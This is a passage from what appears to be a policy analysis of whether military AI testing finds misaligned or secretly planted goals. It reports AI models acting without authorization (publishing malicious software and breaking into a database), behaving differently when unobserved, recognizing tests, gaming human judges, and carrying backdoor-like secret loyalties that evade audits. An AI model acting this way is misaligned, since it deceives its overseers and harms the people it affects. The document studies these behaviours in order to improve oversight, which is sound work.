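Parts A and B clearly do not apply, because Mythos 5 did not try to copy itself out and no foreign power was involved. Part C covers supply chains used to evaluate models, which would include Irregular's test environment. But it requires a "compromise" that could affect the model the Pentagon receives, and a mistaken internet connection is not obviously one. Part D also covers testing systems, but it requires an alteration by somebody without permission, and the connection was a mistake in how the environment was set up.

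Part E comes closer to applying. The open connection was arguably a failure of access controls, but the bill counts such a failure only if it could allow someone to alter, extract, degrade or misuse the model. In this case the model got out through the connection, and nobody else gained access to it. A lawyer might still argue that the model was misused when it attacked strangers.

That leaves Part F as the best fit. Mythos 5 published malicious software and entered a company's database without the company's permission, which looks like "unauthorized autonomous action". Anthropic could object that its instructions had set no limits on the target. It could also point to the words "not previously disclosed", because it had described milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in published reports on its models and considers the break-ins more severe cases of known problems. If the Pentagon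 accepted that disclosing a mild example also covers severe ones, a supplier could avoid many reports by publishing a long list of small faults.

It would be harder to show "deceptive behavior." The model's answers changed when it thought nobody was watching, but the evidence from its activations was weak, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

Anthropic could have met the reporting deadlines. It found the incident on 24 July, so a seven-day report would have been due on 31 July, one day after it told the public. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 27 July, the day it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organizations. But Anthropic might have given the Pentagon the wrong explanation in its first report, because it still thought the incident was mainly an operational failure. The bill also requires updates when a supplier learns something material, which would cover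 Anthropic's change of view in September.

The incident involving the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Both deadlines run from discovery, so Anthropic would not have missed either one during the seven months when nobody knew about the incident.

### Why reporting is not searching

Neither bill would have required the review that uncovered these incidents, so a company that never looked for them could have reported nothing and still complied. Anthropic carried out the review because OpenAI had published an account of its own failure, and Anthropic missed the fourth incident the first time.

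Suppose ten models each have a fault serious enough to report. Their developers find two of the faults in testing and report one. If a law made developers report every fault they found, the Pentagon would learn of two. If thorough audits found eight faults, the Pentagon would learn of four, even if developers still reported only half.

A reporting duty could also discourage testing, because each new audit might find something that a company has to explain to its largest government customer within a week. Banks and Gillibrand's 90-day certificate does not solve this, because a company that does little testing can still honestly certify that it has disclosed every worrying behaviour it knows of.

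Reports can still prompt searches, as OpenAI's did. But OpenAI published its report, while reports under S. 4656 would go to the Pentagon, with rules to protect trade secrets and sensitive vulnerabilities. The bill lists several government offices that must receive the reports, but no other AI suppliers. Unless officials passed on a warning, a rival with the same problem might never know to look for it. The defense secretary could partly address this in the guidance the bill requires, which must include examples of reportable incidents. An example involving a goal that a model learned by accident would at least make clear to suppliers that such a goal is reportable.

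Section 3 of Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to complete realistic testing "under expected operational conditions, including adversarial conditions where feasible", and to get a senior official's written approval, before using AI for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons or certain other purposes. The Pentagon would also have to document the intended targets, the known failure modes and the assumptions behind the system, and monitor it after deployment.

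This might catch the radar-seeking drone from the earlier example. Friendly radars are expected at the front, so a competent tester could well include one. The requirement to write down assumptions might help even more, if it led somebody to notice that every vehicle in training had its radar on. But the bill calls for tests of performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, suitability and resilience. A drone that passed a hundred missions against vehicles with their radars on could score well on all six, and nobody would be legally required to find out what it had learned to pursue.

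The full text of S. 4656 requires no test of a model's goals, and Vincent describes no such requirement in the Banks-Gillibrand bill. Under current law, the most likely place for one is the assessment framework in section 1533. The team writing the framework has until 1 June 2027 and can add such a test without further permission from Congress.

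## Security and alignment in British and Chinese defence AI

The British Ministry of Defence has had compulsory rules for AI since 2024, while the Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models is due in June 2027. The British rules require project teams to show that a trained system does what its owners intend, whether or not an enemy is involved. British research funding separates security from alignment more sharply than the rules do. The ministry takes part in a laboratory that studies hostile threats to AI, while a civilian institute funds work on models' goals. Chinese officials and military writers worry about both attacks on AI and losing control of it, but little is public about what China's armed forces test.

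### What JSP 936 requires

The Ministry of Defence sets out the British rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). They cover almost every defence project that uses AI, though not low-risk uses such as ordinary office software. The document uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

Britain's Ministry of Defence calls a system reliable if its behaviour meets the intended outcomes, robust if it responds appropriately to inputs outside its design, and secure if it is protected against hostile action, among other things. Adversarial robustness therefore falls mostly under security, while a misaligned goal is a failure of reliability. This means a British project team does not need to suspect an attack before looking for misaligned goals.

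| Requirement in JSP 936 | Assumed cause of the flaw | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse security threats, including threats to the data used to develop the AI | Mainly an enemy | Yes |
| Document where training data came from | An enemy, or unsuitable data | Yes |
| Show that the training method and data meet the intent of the requirement | Training | Yes |
| Test across all the conditions the system is meant for, including realistic edge cases | Not specified | Yes |
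| Retest after an update for unwanted new effects | Retraining | Yes |
| Check artificial training data for features that the AI might use and a person would not | Training | No |

The third requirement addresses a known weakness of machine learning, which is that engineers cannot trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, as they can in ordinary software. The ministry therefore makes the team explain how the training produces the required behaviour. If a firm offered Britain the hypothetical drone that learned to fly to radar signals, it would have to explain how its training missions teach a drone to find enemy vehicles. Someone preparing that explanation might notice that every vehicle in those missions had its radar on. The testing rule gives the firm a second chance to find the flaw, because friendly radars are a normal part of the front.

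These rules come closer to requiring a search for learned goals than the four American defence act sections on AI do, but they rely on observed behaviour. The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision, and treats testing as the main safeguard. Testing suits the drone, which behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, better than it suits a language model if the model can recognize a test and behave better during it. JSP 936 does not require testers to check for this. A security analyst could treat the model itself as a possible threat, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues propose, but is not required to.

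The rules are also less binding than the word "must" suggests. They are departmental policy, not statute, and teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. A cover note describes the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. But the ministry forbids teams to adopt AI if too much uncertainty remains after testing, and requires them to withdraw any system that behaves outside acceptable bounds. Hegseth's January memorandum contains no comparable prohibition.

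Each major defence organization must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and its board must give the ministry's second most senior official a yearly statement of ethical assurance. The Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon says indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence about their systems.

### Advice from the ministry's ethics panel

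The Ministry of Defence was preparing to update its approach when its outside advisers on AI ethics met in December 2025. According to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), officials suggested that future work might cover resilience, clearer governance and "alignment with emerging technological and strategic considerations". Here "alignment" plainly means keeping policy consistent with those considerations, not making AI systems pursue the intended goals.

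Panel members also wanted the new document to cover AI agents, recognize what progress towards artificial general intelligence might mean for assurance and human control, and consider the ethical risks of *not* using AI. These were suggestions, and the panel had last met in February, so it probably had little influence on policy. Members asked to meet more often.

The guest speaker, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, discussed AI that helps people choose targets. He argued that a wrong output does harm only if a human accepts and acts on it, so safeguards should concentrate on whether users can challenge the system. Such safeguards protect well against errors that a user can recognize. They would do less against the hypothetical model that learned to rank highest whatever the planner already suspected, because the planner would have no reason to object.

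### Two British research funds

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) and the Alignment Project show how Britain divides the money.

| | LASR | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | November 2024 | July 2025 |
| Announced funding | £8.2 million at launch | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 |
| Source of funds | The government's Integrated Security Fund | Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, AI companies and philanthropic funders |
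| Ministry of Defence's role | Its science laboratory, Dstl, is a partner | None listed |
| Main concern | Attacks on AI and attacks that use it | Models that do not act as people intend |

The government announced LASR at a NATO cyber defence conference. In the speech that LASR (2024) reproduces, a minister said Britain had to stay ahead in an "AI arms race". Plexal, the company that runs LASR's work with industry, lists the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre among the other partners.

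LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* gives the laboratory's purpose as strengthening national security and defence against threats "to and from AI". A threat from AI could include a misaligned model, but the laboratory's calls for proposals focus on other risks. In a 2025 call on AI agents, run with the technology company Cisco, LASR asked for ways to protect the systems through which agents find each other, the confidential computing they use and the tools around them. In a call from early 2026, it said that more capable systems "face greater exposure to misuse or attack".

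LASR treated the danger as coming from outside the agent. This is more significant than SABER's omission of goals, because LASR's calls concern agents, which pursue goals in a way that SABER's sensor models do not.

The Alignment Project belongs to the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the British government's civilian science department, and funds research on making AI act as people intend. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, by the newsletter Transformer, notes that the launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding, apparently in the action plan that led to AI Forge. AI Forge studies attacks and learned goals under separate headings, but both have military sponsors. In Britain, different institutions with different funders study the two.

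By February 2026 the project had funded 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money. The full list of funders includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charities, but no defence body. OpenAI therefore helped fund the search for hidden goals that its own models might have, apparently without contributions from the armed forces that might use those models.

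The £27 million for alignment and LASR's £8.2 million are not a fair measure of whether the British state cares more about goals than about attacks. Much of the larger sum came from outside the government, and LASR's figure covers only its launch. The alignment money may also be less secure. In February the government promised a second round of grants that summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants would follow.

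The two efforts are linked because the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, was a founding partner of LASR. A method developed with alignment funding could reach Dstl through LASR, but there is no public evidence that one has.

The institute also cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The ministry, by contrast, can make access a condition of purchase, and JSP 936 recommends considering access to data and algorithms, as well as to the finished model, when drawing up contracts. Such access seems to have helped in the blind audit by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. If the supplier agreed to the terms, an audit combining the ministry's contracts with the institute's researchers would therefore have a better chance of detecting misaligned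 goals than one by either body alone.

### Loss of control in British policy

In autumn 2026 the British government began to treat loss of control over AI as a national security issue. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out plans to examine how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules could protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. The government also wants to work out how organizations should report near misses and how it should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents.

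Ministers are considering using a cyber security law to address both attackers and a system's own behaviour. This is some of the best British evidence that preparing for attackers can widen into concern about how the system itself behaves. But the essential services involved are ones such as hospitals and utilities, and the Ministry of Defence was not among the bodies that issued the plans. Parliament has not yet seen the details. A system can also have a misaligned goal without evading oversight.

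On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further before a parliamentary committee, quoting a letter from the institute. The institute believed, with much uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that in the letter the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

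Burnham proposed four principles for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Another is that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Together, these two principles come close to amounting to a call for alignment audits.

Burnham said the change came from the institute's letter and from talks with other leaders and AI companies. He mentioned a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in the same answer, but not as the source of his concern about control. This fits the thesis that searching for goals that nobody planted needs its own sponsor and its own reason. None of the principles yet binds companies that supply the armed forces.

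### Three worries in Chinese writing

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the Georgetown research centre CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. In these articles, defence experts expected technical problems to hold back the Chinese military's use of AI, including problems with data, network security, testing and the trustworthiness of the resulting systems.

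"Untrustworthy" can describe an AI that an enemy deceives, one that performs badly, or one that its commanders cannot control. The radar-seeking drone would be deceived if an enemy transmitter lured it into an empty field, and would be performing badly if it got lost in fog. If it flies skilfully to a friendly radar, neither description fits well. That is a failure of control in the sense that the drone is not doing what its commander wants, although it may still obey an order to stop.

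China's civilian standards are clearer about these distinctions. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, lists adversarial attacks separately from weak robustness and unreliable output. It also raises the possibility of a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from humans. The second version, from 2025, gives loss of control more prominence. The framework therefore covers a danger that can arise without an adversary, but it is guidance for civilian developers and does not require the armed forces to test anything.

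Official statements on military AI put more weight on the ability to intervene. In a 2021 position paper for a UN arms conference, China called on states to keep weapons under human control and ensure that people can halt them at any time. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both statements concern who has authority over a weapon. An officer who can halt the drone may save the friendly radar if somebody notices in time, but halting the drone will not show the officer why it turned towards the radar.

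The Communist Party's insistence on absolute command of the armed forces gives China a reason to worry, even in peacetime, about a weapon that pursues its own goals. It could also lead officers to test mainly for obedience. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this can happen outside China too.

### What public documents can show about demand

Journal articles are weak evidence of what the Chinese military buys. They show which concerns Chinese experts are willing to publish, and an author who wants research funding has a reason to emphasise unsolved problems. A diplomatic paper is even weaker evidence, because its readers are foreign governments whose weapons China would like to restrain.

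Contracts are better evidence, and some are public. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) analysed more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. It examined who won the contracts but did not cover how the buyers tested the work. A researcher could search such notices for mentions of testing against decoys or testing for unintended behaviour, though the most sensitive contracts are presumably missing.

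Britain publishes more than China, but not everything. The ministry removed references to internal policies from the public version of JSP 936. The second part, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a discussion tool made with Dstl. British testers could therefore already be looking for hidden goals under guidance that outsiders cannot read. But the ministry puts its compulsory directions in the first part and reserves the second for guidance and best practice. The first part includes no test for hidden goals, which is fairly good evidence that no duty to run one exists, but much weaker evidence that nobody in the ministry does. Outsiders have no comparable Chinese rulebook to check for such a duty.

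## Whether preparing for an enemy leads to a search for hidden goals

No known rule in the United States, Britain or China requires military testers to look for goals that a model learned by accident, so each armed force must decide for itself whether to look. One line of argument predicts that fear of the enemy will lead it to do so. It holds that a weapon that pursues the wrong goal loses battles, and that an enemy will exploit any condition that makes a system misbehave, whether a saboteur planted the fault or ordinary training produced it. If a force searches for such conditions as thoroughly as its enemy would, it will therefore find learned goals as well as planted ones.

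Discussions of this argument often merge the claims that armed forces have a reason to search for hidden goals, that they do search, and that their methods would succeed. But a force can have an excellent reason to search and not do it, or search hard with a method that could never work.

### Misaligned goals as a military weakness

A model with the wrong goal is a bad weapon even if no enemy learns of the fault. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* gives the example of a model whose learned goal is to find the closest person who resembles its training photographs of valid targets. It would work well until a civilian resembled one of the photographs.

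*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that as AI models improve, trust will become the main obstacle to using them for planning or intelligence. Until recently, the main obstacle was that the models weren't good enough. A planning model is far more useful when connected to the command network, but a careful commander would connect it only with good reason to believe that it pursues the right objective. The "decisive edge" would then go to whoever can field systems they can rely on.

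AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares alignment to the light weight of the F-16 fighter, which looked like a handicap but made the aircraft better. The company does alignment research and wants more public money for the field, so it stands to gain if readers accept the comparison. As evidence, it cites ten papers in which methods related to alignment also improved performance, for example at mathematics or factual accuracy. That is a reason to use those methods, but a method that makes a model better at mathematics need not reveal its goals, so a military could adopt all of them without searching for hidden goals.

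The idea also has some support inside the armed forces. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, by one author at the US Air Force and another at the National Intelligence University, proposes five criteria that a system must meet before use. Alignment comes first, because a misaligned system can be an active liability rather than just a tool that fails. But a system would meet this criterion if extensive testing showed no violation of certain constraints, and a system that has learned a misaligned goal could pass such a test. The paper acknowledges that testing may miss how a system behaves in unprecedented situations, and it covers only narrow systems under human supervision.

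The claim that a wrong goal loses battles is weaker if the goal rarely affects what the system does. Suppose one drone succeeds in 90% of its missions and has no learned fault. Another succeeds in 94%, but in one mission in 1,000 it attacks its own side. A procurement office that counted only successes would buy the second drone, and could fly it hundreds of times before it attacked its own side. The reason to search for hidden goals is the severity of the rare failure, which average performance doesn't show.

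Failure in battle doesn't always lead to a quick repair. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, counts "unpredicted failures of our own technology" as a form of technological surprise, alongside new enemy weapons. Its example is the torpedoes that American submarines carried at the start of their war in the Second World War, which ran too deep and often failed to explode. The US Navy needed nearly two years to correct them, even though submarine crews could see that a ship hadn't sunk. If a language model slants its briefings, nobody may notice. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues for testing on the grounds that a tool that fails in a trial does a commander less harm than one that fails in a crisis.

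### What an enemy could learn from stolen weights

An enemy in the field has few chances to discover a learned goal. It may see a drone for only minutes at a time, and it may lose a vehicle in each experiment. Stealing the model's weights would remove these limits. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, warns in its report on securing model weights that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

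An enemy that has the model's weights can run the model as often as its computers allow, without the supplier seeing the queries. It can calculate which change to a scene most alters the model's choice, much as trigger inversion does. It can also edit the network. CNAS describes how Anthropic suppressed the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing a test, after which the model misbehaved more. An enemy could do the same, so a model's good behaviour in tests would not protect its owners.

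A force that takes model theft seriously should therefore assume that its enemy may come to know the model's goals better than the force does. The risk is greater for a force that uses a commercial model through the developer's servers, because a thief would have weights that the force itself lacks. Replacing the stolen model might not help, since a replacement trained on the same missions could easily share its goal.

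The risk that an enemy will steal a model and search it for faults is probably the strongest link between security and misaligned goals, but it doesn't guarantee that the defender will search too. An enemy can stop once it finds one useful fault, while the defender would like to find them all. The more natural response to theft is better security. Each improvement makes a private search by the enemy less likely, which weakens this reason for the defender to search but leaves any hidden goal in the model.

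The vocabulary of security has a similar gap. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) follows the usual practice of separating confidentiality, which a thief breaches by copying the weights, from integrity, which it defines as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications. The hypothetical drone that learned to fly to radar signals would meet that definition of integrity, because nobody modified it.

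### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal model covertly serves a particular person, company or state, called its principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a loyalty as secret only if someone instilled it deliberately and operators, auditors and users don't know about it. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which links a fixed trigger to a fixed action, a secretly loyal model might look for a chance to help its principal in every conversation and choose how to help. A model used for intelligence analysis that is loyal to a foreign state might play down that state's forces in one report and leave a warning out of the next.

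A state has a strong motive to plant a secret loyalty in a rival's AI model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that a state that subverted a widely used American model could gain a great deal of leverage while the United States remained largely unaware. A defence ministry thus has an ordinary security reason to ask what a model is trying to achieve. Without a fixed trigger or a fixed bad output to search for, testers would have to look for the model's aim, as they would with an unintended goal learned in training.

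The same test can also detect behaviour that nobody intended. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. If that explanation is right, this was not a secret loyalty by the agenda's definition, because nobody intended it. A tester could still have found it by comparing the model's treatment of Musk with its treatment of other public figures.

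Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how hard it is to find a narrow secret loyalty in a model. They trained three sizes of the Qwen-2.5 language model to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user already had extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. Otherwise the models behaved as normal assistants. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions. When another politician stood to benefit, they showed it at most once in 100 conversations.

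The auditors could only send prompts and read the answers. They tried five techniques, including asking directly and writing the start of the model's answer for it. They found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew what kind of user would activate it. When they knew the politician's name, the best combination of technique and model succeeded 17% of the time. An automated auditing tool did little better at distinguishing the loyal models from untrained ones until it had both the name and the activating condition.

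In this experiment, knowing whom the model served was more useful than knowing when it acted. That favours a military tester, who can list likely enemies. But the list doesn't help the tester find a goal that serves nobody, such as a drone's tendency to fly to radar signals.

Even with a list, the search requires many audits. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying every plausible principal under every plausible condition, with perhaps 20 automated audits for each pair. A ministry with 50 suspects and 200 conditions would need 200,000 audits, or twice as many if it repeated each one on an untrained model for comparison. The comparison is important because, with full information in the prompts, the smallest untrained model also looked loyal in 70% of audits. The researchers think methods that use a model's internal activations may do better, but they did not test any.

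In reply to a reader, one of the research agenda's authors pictured secret loyalties arising in a world where people can instil goals in AI systems fairly well and worry less about accidental ones. A ministry could reasonably fund research on secret loyalties and conclude that others should deal with accidental goals.

Banerjee and Aarne blur the distinction between planted and accidental goals by listing misaligned AI agents among the four main actors who might tamper with a model, along with nation-states, human insiders and terrorist organizations. They reason that a misaligned model that helps build its successor could pass on its own goal. A model would then have planted the successor's goal, though no person wanted it. A security team looking for tampering would have reason to look for that goal, but not for the accident that gave the earlier model its goal.

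### Models as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to look for hidden goals that doesn't depend on an enemy. American rules on insider threats cover anyone who uses authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. This includes a clerk who leaks a file by mistake and one who believes the leak is right. AI models now have authorized access too. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff create on it can work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

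The rules mostly refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not apply to a model. Pistillo and colleagues propose that the government close this gap by testing each model in the setting where it will work to see whether it would misuse its access, monitoring it continuously, and listing the behaviours that would disqualify it, as officials already do for people with security clearances.

Because the rules apply regardless of motive, testers would not have to decide whether a fault was sabotage or an accident. The armed forces also have long experience of vetting their own people. The memorandum describes models as "functionally indistinguishable" from human staff, which understates the risk in one respect, since a careless clerk affects one office while a faulty model may have copies in thousands.

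The approach works less well for a model that does harm without exceeding its authority. The radar-seeking drone uses only the access it needs to fly, and a model that ranks targets to please the planner opens no forbidden files and contacts no outsiders. A monitor designed to detect leaks, theft or sabotage could run for months without flagging either one.

### Goals that an attacker's search would miss

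Some learned goals cause harm without depending on any condition that an enemy could create or wait for. Suppose a supply model was rewarded in training for keeping depots full, because full depots usually meant well-supplied units. In war it keeps the depots full while units at the front run short. The enemy benefits but can do nothing to trigger the fault, which is always present. A red team scored the way SABER's is would have no reason to report it.

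A defender of the argument could answer that a constant fault is easier to find, since any competent tester would see it. Banerjee and Aarne say much the same about political bias, which testers can usually uncover by asking a model many political questions. But this depends on the tests measuring the right thing. If an exercise scored the supply model on how full the depots were, the model would get an excellent score despite its fault.

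A wrong goal can even raise a test score. CNAS recounts an experiment in which a robotic arm was trained on human feedback to grasp objects. It learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that the people judging it through the camera thought it had grasped the object. A tester who expects faults to show up as poor performance would miss this one.

More capable models can also recognize when they are being tested. In some alignment tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness that it might be under evaluation more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. A staged attack is particularly easy to recognize as a test. CNAS recommends building evaluation environments that closely imitate real national security systems, as cyber ranges imitate real networks, which would help until models learned to distinguish the imitations from the real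 systems.

A badly designed search for hidden goals could make them harder to find. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they state an intention to deceive. If the government rejected every model that wrote such a statement, developers would have an incentive to train models not to write them. The models might still deceive, but without the most useful warning sign. A military that wanted to find hidden goals would have to reward suppliers for disclosing evidence of them.

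### Random trials and directed searches

Even a tester who measures the right thing may never meet the revealing condition. Consider an invented air-defence model that learned to shoot down anything flying low along a valley, because in training only enemy aircraft did so. Suppose a friendly aircraft flies low along a valley in one decision out of 100,000. The calculation for the drone and the friendly radar assumed that the fault always appeared and that testers always noticed it. Without those assumptions, the chance that a series of independent trials reveals the fault is

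$$P(\text{found}) = 1-(1-c\,d\,r)^n$$

Here n is the number of trials, c is the share of trials that contain the condition, d is the chance that the model misbehaves when the condition arises in a test, and r is the chance that the testers recognize the misbehaviour.

Suppose first that the model always fires and the testers always notice, so d and r are both 1. In 10,000 random trials, the testers would have about a 9.5% chance of finding the fault, so the model would pass with a perfect record about nine times out of ten. If it then made a million decisions in service, it would fire on its own side ten times on average. The testers would need about 300,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

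If somebody suspects that low flight matters and stages it, c becomes 1 and a single trial is enough, as with the friendly radar. Even if the model fires only 30% of the time and the testers recognize only half of those errors, 20 staged trials have about a 96% chance of finding the fault, compared with about 1.5% for 10,000 random trials.

The advantage depends on the suspicion being right. In the table, each team has 10,000 trials, and a directed team works from a list of 2,000 situations.

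| Search | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| Random missions | 9.5% |
| Five trials of each situation, with low friendly flight on the list | 100% |
| Five trials of each situation, with low friendly flight missing from the list | 0% |
| Fault needs two listed features together, and each trial stages a different pair | 0.5% |
| Any search, if the model recognizes the test and holds its fire | 0% |

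The 0.5% comes from the about two million possible pairs. A directed search can thus do worse than a random one, because random trials at least follow real-world frequencies. A sensible team would divide its budget between the two kinds of search.

A team preparing for an enemy would base its list on what an enemy can do, such as jamming a radar or launching decoys. It might leave out low flight by friendly pilots, because the enemy does not control them. But the enemy could make low flight more common by placing missiles that cover the higher altitudes. Friendly pilots would fly low to avoid the missiles, and the condition might then arise in one decision out of 500, or 2,000 times in a million decisions. The enemy would have set off a learned fault on a large scale without knowing that the fault existed.

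This supports the CNAS paper's warning that hidden misalignment may be more likely to surface in war, when conditions are unfamiliar and enemies are trying to disrupt AI systems. It also suggests that, rather than attacking the model, a red team would do better to consider how the enemy's plans would change its own side's behaviour, and then test the model in the resulting situations.

### Whether armed forces search

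Armed forces have long had reason to look for faults that no enemy caused. CNAS cites the Patriot air-defence system. In 1991 a timing error kept Patriot batteries from stopping a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Such incidents led to decades of investment in testing, which worked reasonably well for ordinary software, but tracing a program's rules does not help with a neural network.

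There is little public evidence of an equivalent effort for learned goals. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds few proper benchmarking studies of any kind for national security and proposes a shared set of military tests. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists misalignment, adversarial compromise and bad data among the faults that could lead to attacks on the wrong targets. It also warns that the commercial models in such systems may not have been tested enough for security and reliability.

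*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the work. Most respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. They agreed that the government lacks an independent capacity to test AI, but disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered. The foreword, by a retired Air Force general and the head of the institute that ran the survey, describes a gap "between judgment and action". Many people in this field seem to believe that there is reason to search for hidden goals and that this has not been done.

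Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, explained part of this gap before today's language models existed. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he argued that superior technology may deter attacks but cannot deter accidents. He expected the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, because it brings complex and opaque systems into use. He wanted the military to shift some of the "immense energy" it spends preparing for malevolence to planning for inadvertence, which assumes that preparing for enemies does not automatically cover accidents. He made the same general point in Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018): "Error is as important as malevolence." Danzig was writing mainly about accidents of all kinds, so his argument bears only indirectly on tests for goals.

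Commanders' short time horizons also discourage a search for hidden goals. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that the Pentagon might not have set up checks on how AI affects its users "because of the pace and the urgency" of deployment. The outlet also reports that about two weeks into a conflict, forces run through their planned targets and demand new ones. A test for hidden goals would delay a tool that a commander needs today, and the failure it is meant to prevent may happen under somebody else's command. The military could solve this by testing before a war, when delay does less harm, but the Pentagon already prefers speed in peacetime.

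Rivalry adds to the pressure. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that military competition in AI is a true arms race, but warns that believing in one could lead countries to cut corners on testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* gives a case for speed, that extreme scepticism could give an advantage to "less scrupulous competitors". Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, reply that a country cannot dominate AI without better ways to understand and test it. They may well be right over ten years, but within a single budget cycle a rival's new weapon is easier to see than a fault in one's own.

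Congress could change the incentives, but its interests overlap with the Pentagon's mainly on security. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, identifies AI cybersecurity as one area where the two appear to agree, and suspects that the Pentagon may make its framework for assessing models less focused on safety than the statute's wording implies. The act also orders the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI, and the agencies could choose to include tests of a model's goals.

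A military can also protect itself without searching for hidden goals. CNAS advises agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one misaligned model does not affect everything, and the agenda on secret loyalties recommends several suppliers for different reasons. Using several developers limits the damage from a misaligned model or a secretly loyal one, unless the developers train their models so similarly that they learn the same wrong goal.

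CNAS proposes an exercise that may be the easiest extension of existing military practice. A red team plays the force's own model instead of the enemy. The team gets the access the model would have, such as email accounts or code repositories, and tries to do harm without setting off the safeguards. Military red teams already have most of the skills for this. A commander would learn from the exercise whether the safeguards could contain a model that had turned against its operators, but not whether the model on the network had done so.
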